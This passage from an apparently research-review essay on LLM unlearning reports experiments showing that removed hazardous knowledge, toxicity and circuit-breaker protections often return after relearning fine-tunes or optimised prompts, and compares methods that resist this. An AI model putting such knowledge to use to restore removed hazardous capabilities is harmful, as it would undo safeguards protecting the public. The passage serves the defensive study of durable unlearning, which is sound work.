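| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 40.4 | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, high learning rate | 33.9 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, low learning rate | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO, high learning rate | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |

Qwen3-14B recovered even though its activations had moved farther than Llama's had when Llama was ruined. Llama also recovered less after NPO than after mild gradient ascent, although NPO had moved its activations only half as far. One reason may be that the distance is in raw units, and activations are larger in some models than in others. A developer would have to calibrate the measure for each combination of model, method and data, which means running relearning tests anyway.

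Two other measures gave similar results. Centered kernel alignment compares which inputs a layer represents similarly before and after training. A score of 1 means the pattern is unchanged, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. Under aggressive gradient ascent, the score dropped close to zero in most layers and did not recover. Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in each parameter, also fell permanently.

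### Why prompts and rounding restored nothing

Relearning changes the parameters, but Xu and colleagues also tried four ways of recovering the forgotten text that change them little or not at all. They used the Yi-6B model unlearned at 6 × 10⁻⁶, which scored 0% on the forget set.

| Attempt | Forget set accuracy | PCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 31.7 |
| Rounding the parameters to 4 bits (quantisation) | 0.00% | 32.2 |
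| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% | 30.8 |
| Rephrased inputs | 0.03% | 29.1 |
| A known jailbreak prompt | 0.03% | 30.0 |
| Relearning | 78.21% | 1.0 |

A prompt changes only the input, which still passes through the same damaged layers. The nearly constant PCA distance fits this explanation. Quantisation does change the parameters, but only slightly. Earlier work found that it can bring back unlearned text, presumably because rounding erases very small parameter changes. The changes that caused this collapse were probably too large for rounding to erase.

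The result covers one collapsed model and a few simple prompts, so a more thorough search might have found something. It does show that a developer who tests a collapsed model only with prompts could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

### Why a privacy test misled

Some unlearning studies test whether an outsider could tell which texts were in the training data. The test that Xu and colleagues used scores a text by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens the model rated least likely. Texts from the training data tend to score higher because training raises the probabilities of even their least likely tokens. The test reports an AUC, the chance that a random text from the forget set scores higher than a random text from the retain set. At 50%, the scores don't help tell which set a text came from.

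| | Original | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC at 5 × 10⁻⁶ (recoverable) | 70.9% | 23.2% | 68.0% |
| AUC at 3 × 10⁻⁵ (not recovered) | 70.9% | 26.1% | 74.5% |

Judged by the AUC, the model at 3 × 10⁻⁵ appeared to forget the unwanted text and then, after relearning, to remember it better than the original model had. Yet its accuracy on that text never exceeded 2.1%. Its perplexity was 137,000 on the forget set and 758,000 on the retain set, both worse than uniform guessing among Yi's 64,000 tokens. The AUC was misleading because it only compares the two sets with each other, and relearning had made the forget set slightly less improbable than the retain set.

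The low values after unlearning are misleading too. With an AUC of 26%, an outsider who always picks the less likely of two texts would identify the one from the forget set 74% of the time. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they trained fourteen unlearned models further. The AUC, averaged over five such tests, fell for thirteen of them, but its average distance from 50% only fell from 33 to 32 points. Evaluators should therefore measure the distance from 50% or, better, from the value for a retrained model.

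### Does relearning recover knowledge or teach it again?

Fine-tuning a model on the forget set could simply teach it the material again. This may have happened with Yi-6B, where relearning often raised accuracy on the forget set above its original level, in one case to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had usefully reorganised the model's activations, but extra training on the same texts is a simpler explanation.

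They also retrained the collapsed model on retained data and on unrelated data, neither of which contained the unwanted texts. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, which was 0% before this retraining.

| Amount of relearning data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
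| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated data cannot have taught the model those particular abstracts and programs, so most of its accuracy on them must come from something that survived the collapse. That could be general language ability rather than memory of the texts, because a capable model can predict much of any abstract or program without having trained on it. Xu and colleagues had no model retrained without the texts, so they could not measure how much of the accuracy this explains. The run on unrelated data is therefore good evidence that the collapse blocked general language ability without destroying it, but weaker evidence that particular facts survived.

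Yin and colleagues used a stricter design, in which models relearned twenty questions about TOFU's invented authors and were then tested on other questions from the forget set. None of the fourteen unlearning methods resisted relearning, including PDU, whose utility score had been zero. PDU's overlap with the correct answers reached 0.43 after relearning, whereas its average on four forgetting measures had been 0.02. So a model that had failed the utility test could soon write suitable answers again. The overlap score is not reliable evidence that the model recovered facts, however, because Lu and colleagues' retrained model scored 0.38 on a similar measure.

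### Hazardous knowledge

Multiple-choice questions give a clearer answer because the accuracy expected from guessing is known. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided hazardous questions into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn both groups, retrained it on the larger group and tested it on the smaller one.

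RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, lowered accuracy on computer security from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Relearning raised it to 54.6%, recovering about nine tenths of the loss. In biology, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and returned to 49.8%. Some of the gain may come from practice with the question format, but a model that had lost the facts could not have answered so many new questions correctly. This fits the view of Dang and colleagues that a random vector obscures the knowledge rather than removing it.

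### Toxic behaviour

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, asked the same question about toxic language. They trained two older models, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B, to write less of it, then retrained them on ten toxic examples. An automated classifier rated the toxicity of their continuations of new prompts from 0 to 1. The original models had scored 0.513 and 0.486.

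| Method | GPT-2 Medium, detoxified | GPT-2 Medium, relearned | Gemma-2B, detoxified | Gemma-2B, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

Toxicity returned in nine of the ten cases, though often only partly. In two of them it rose above the original level, so the models must also have learned new toxicity during relearning. The researchers would have needed to train the original models on the same ten examples to separate recovered toxicity from new toxicity.

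Relearning on 1,000 non-toxic examples had much less effect than relearning on toxic ones. Toxicity changed by less than 0.02 in nine cases. The exception was Gemma-2B with DPO, where it rose by 0.06, exactly as much as after relearning on toxic examples.

These results do not show what happens to unsafe behaviour after degenerate collapse, because the detoxified models still worked. Gemma-2B's MMLU score stayed within a percentage point of the original 41.8%. Training on ordinary data can restore the general abilities of some collapsed models, so unsafe behaviour that depends on those abilities might return with them, but this experiment did not test that.

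### Where the removed knowledge remains

Shankar and colleagues classify both gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing behaviour without reliably disrupting the knowledge inside the model. Activation measurements support this classification when the unlearning is mild. Xu and colleagues found almost no change in the leading directions of any layer after a single gradient-ascent request on Yi-6B. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations stayed nearly the same in the first two thirds of the layers after unlearning and changed sharply only in the later ones.

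Xiao and colleagues explain why such changes are easy to undo. They applied principal component analysis to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components and left the minor ones largely as they were. Relearning then often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant components. Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses in component *k* as about

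1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

where σₖ² is the component's variance, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change in a dominant component, it has reversed only about 3% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning would therefore last longer if it changed the minor components. The mean PCA distance cannot detect such changes, because it follows only the two leading directions.

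*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how a model can hold knowledge that doesn't affect its output. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the Acropolis example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 5 and 3. If knowledge shifts the last activation in a direction that raises every token's score equally, it has no effect on the text, however much of it the activation contains. The proof shows that such a model can exist, not that unlearning has to produce one.

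To look for hidden knowledge, researchers trained a small decoder on the activations of each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. One question from a news benchmark asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end of the network.

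Such results need to be compared with those from a model retrained without the removed data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested image classifiers that had unlearned one kind of object, such as aeroplanes. A simple classifier trained on their activations could still pick out the forgotten objects, but this method also worked fairly well on a model that had never trained on those objects, because features learned from other images carry over.

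*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a clear case of concealment in a very small network. Training had pushed a useful signal below the threshold at which it affected the output, and restoring a single parameter partly exposed it. The paper cautions that language models may not follow the same dynamics.

### Methods that resist relearning

Some methods do make relearning harder. Xiao and colleagues developed MCU, which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mostly on the minor ones. They combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradient instead. The table shows results on computer security questions. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers to be at right angles to their original values.

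| | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

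With the best combination, the model still scored near chance after relearning and lost almost no general knowledge. This is the strongest evidence so far that unlearning can last and stay confined to its target. MCU alone barely helped RMU, and with MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR.

REPO, the most resistant method in the toxicity experiments, trains a small classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless text using each token's activations, while training the model to make those activations indistinguishable. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, similarly trains a model against decoders designed to extract the unwanted knowledge from several layers. After relearning on the news benchmark, a PARS model reproduced 61% less of the exact wording than a model trained with an earlier method designed to resist relearning, but its knowledge of the content was only 19% lower.

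Resistance to relearning is of little use if the model no longer works. Yin and colleagues' extra training lowered average overlap with held-out answers after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but also lowered average utility from 0.27 to 0.11. The most extreme case was RMU, where overlap after relearning fell from 0.47 to 0.03 and utility fell to zero. Overlap scores cannot show whether that model had lost the facts or only the ability to write. A report of resistance should therefore include the model's general ability before and after relearning.

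### Hosted and released models

The risk from hidden knowledge depends on who can train the model. If users of a hosted model can only send prompts, and prompts cannot unblock the knowledge, blocking it may be nearly as safe as deleting it. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that optimised prompts raised the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium detoxified with DPO from 0.224 to 0.660, above the original model's level. But finding those prompts used the internal activations of both the original and the detoxified model, which users of a hosted service cannot see. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models exposes those models to relearning, even if it never releases the weights.

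A relearning test with a fixed budget gives only a lower limit on what someone could recover with more attempts once the weights are public. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the recovered share grows with the number of relearning steps, although they argue that the minor components would resist even very long relearning.

Relearning can also happen by accident. Someone who adapts a downloaded model to an unrelated task may restore knowledge that its developer tried to remove, as O'Brien and colleagues saw when training on encyclopedia text undid circuit breakers. Repairing a collapsed model carries the same risk, because a developer would naturally train it on retained data, and doing so restored most of the accuracy on the forget set in Xu and colleagues' experiment.
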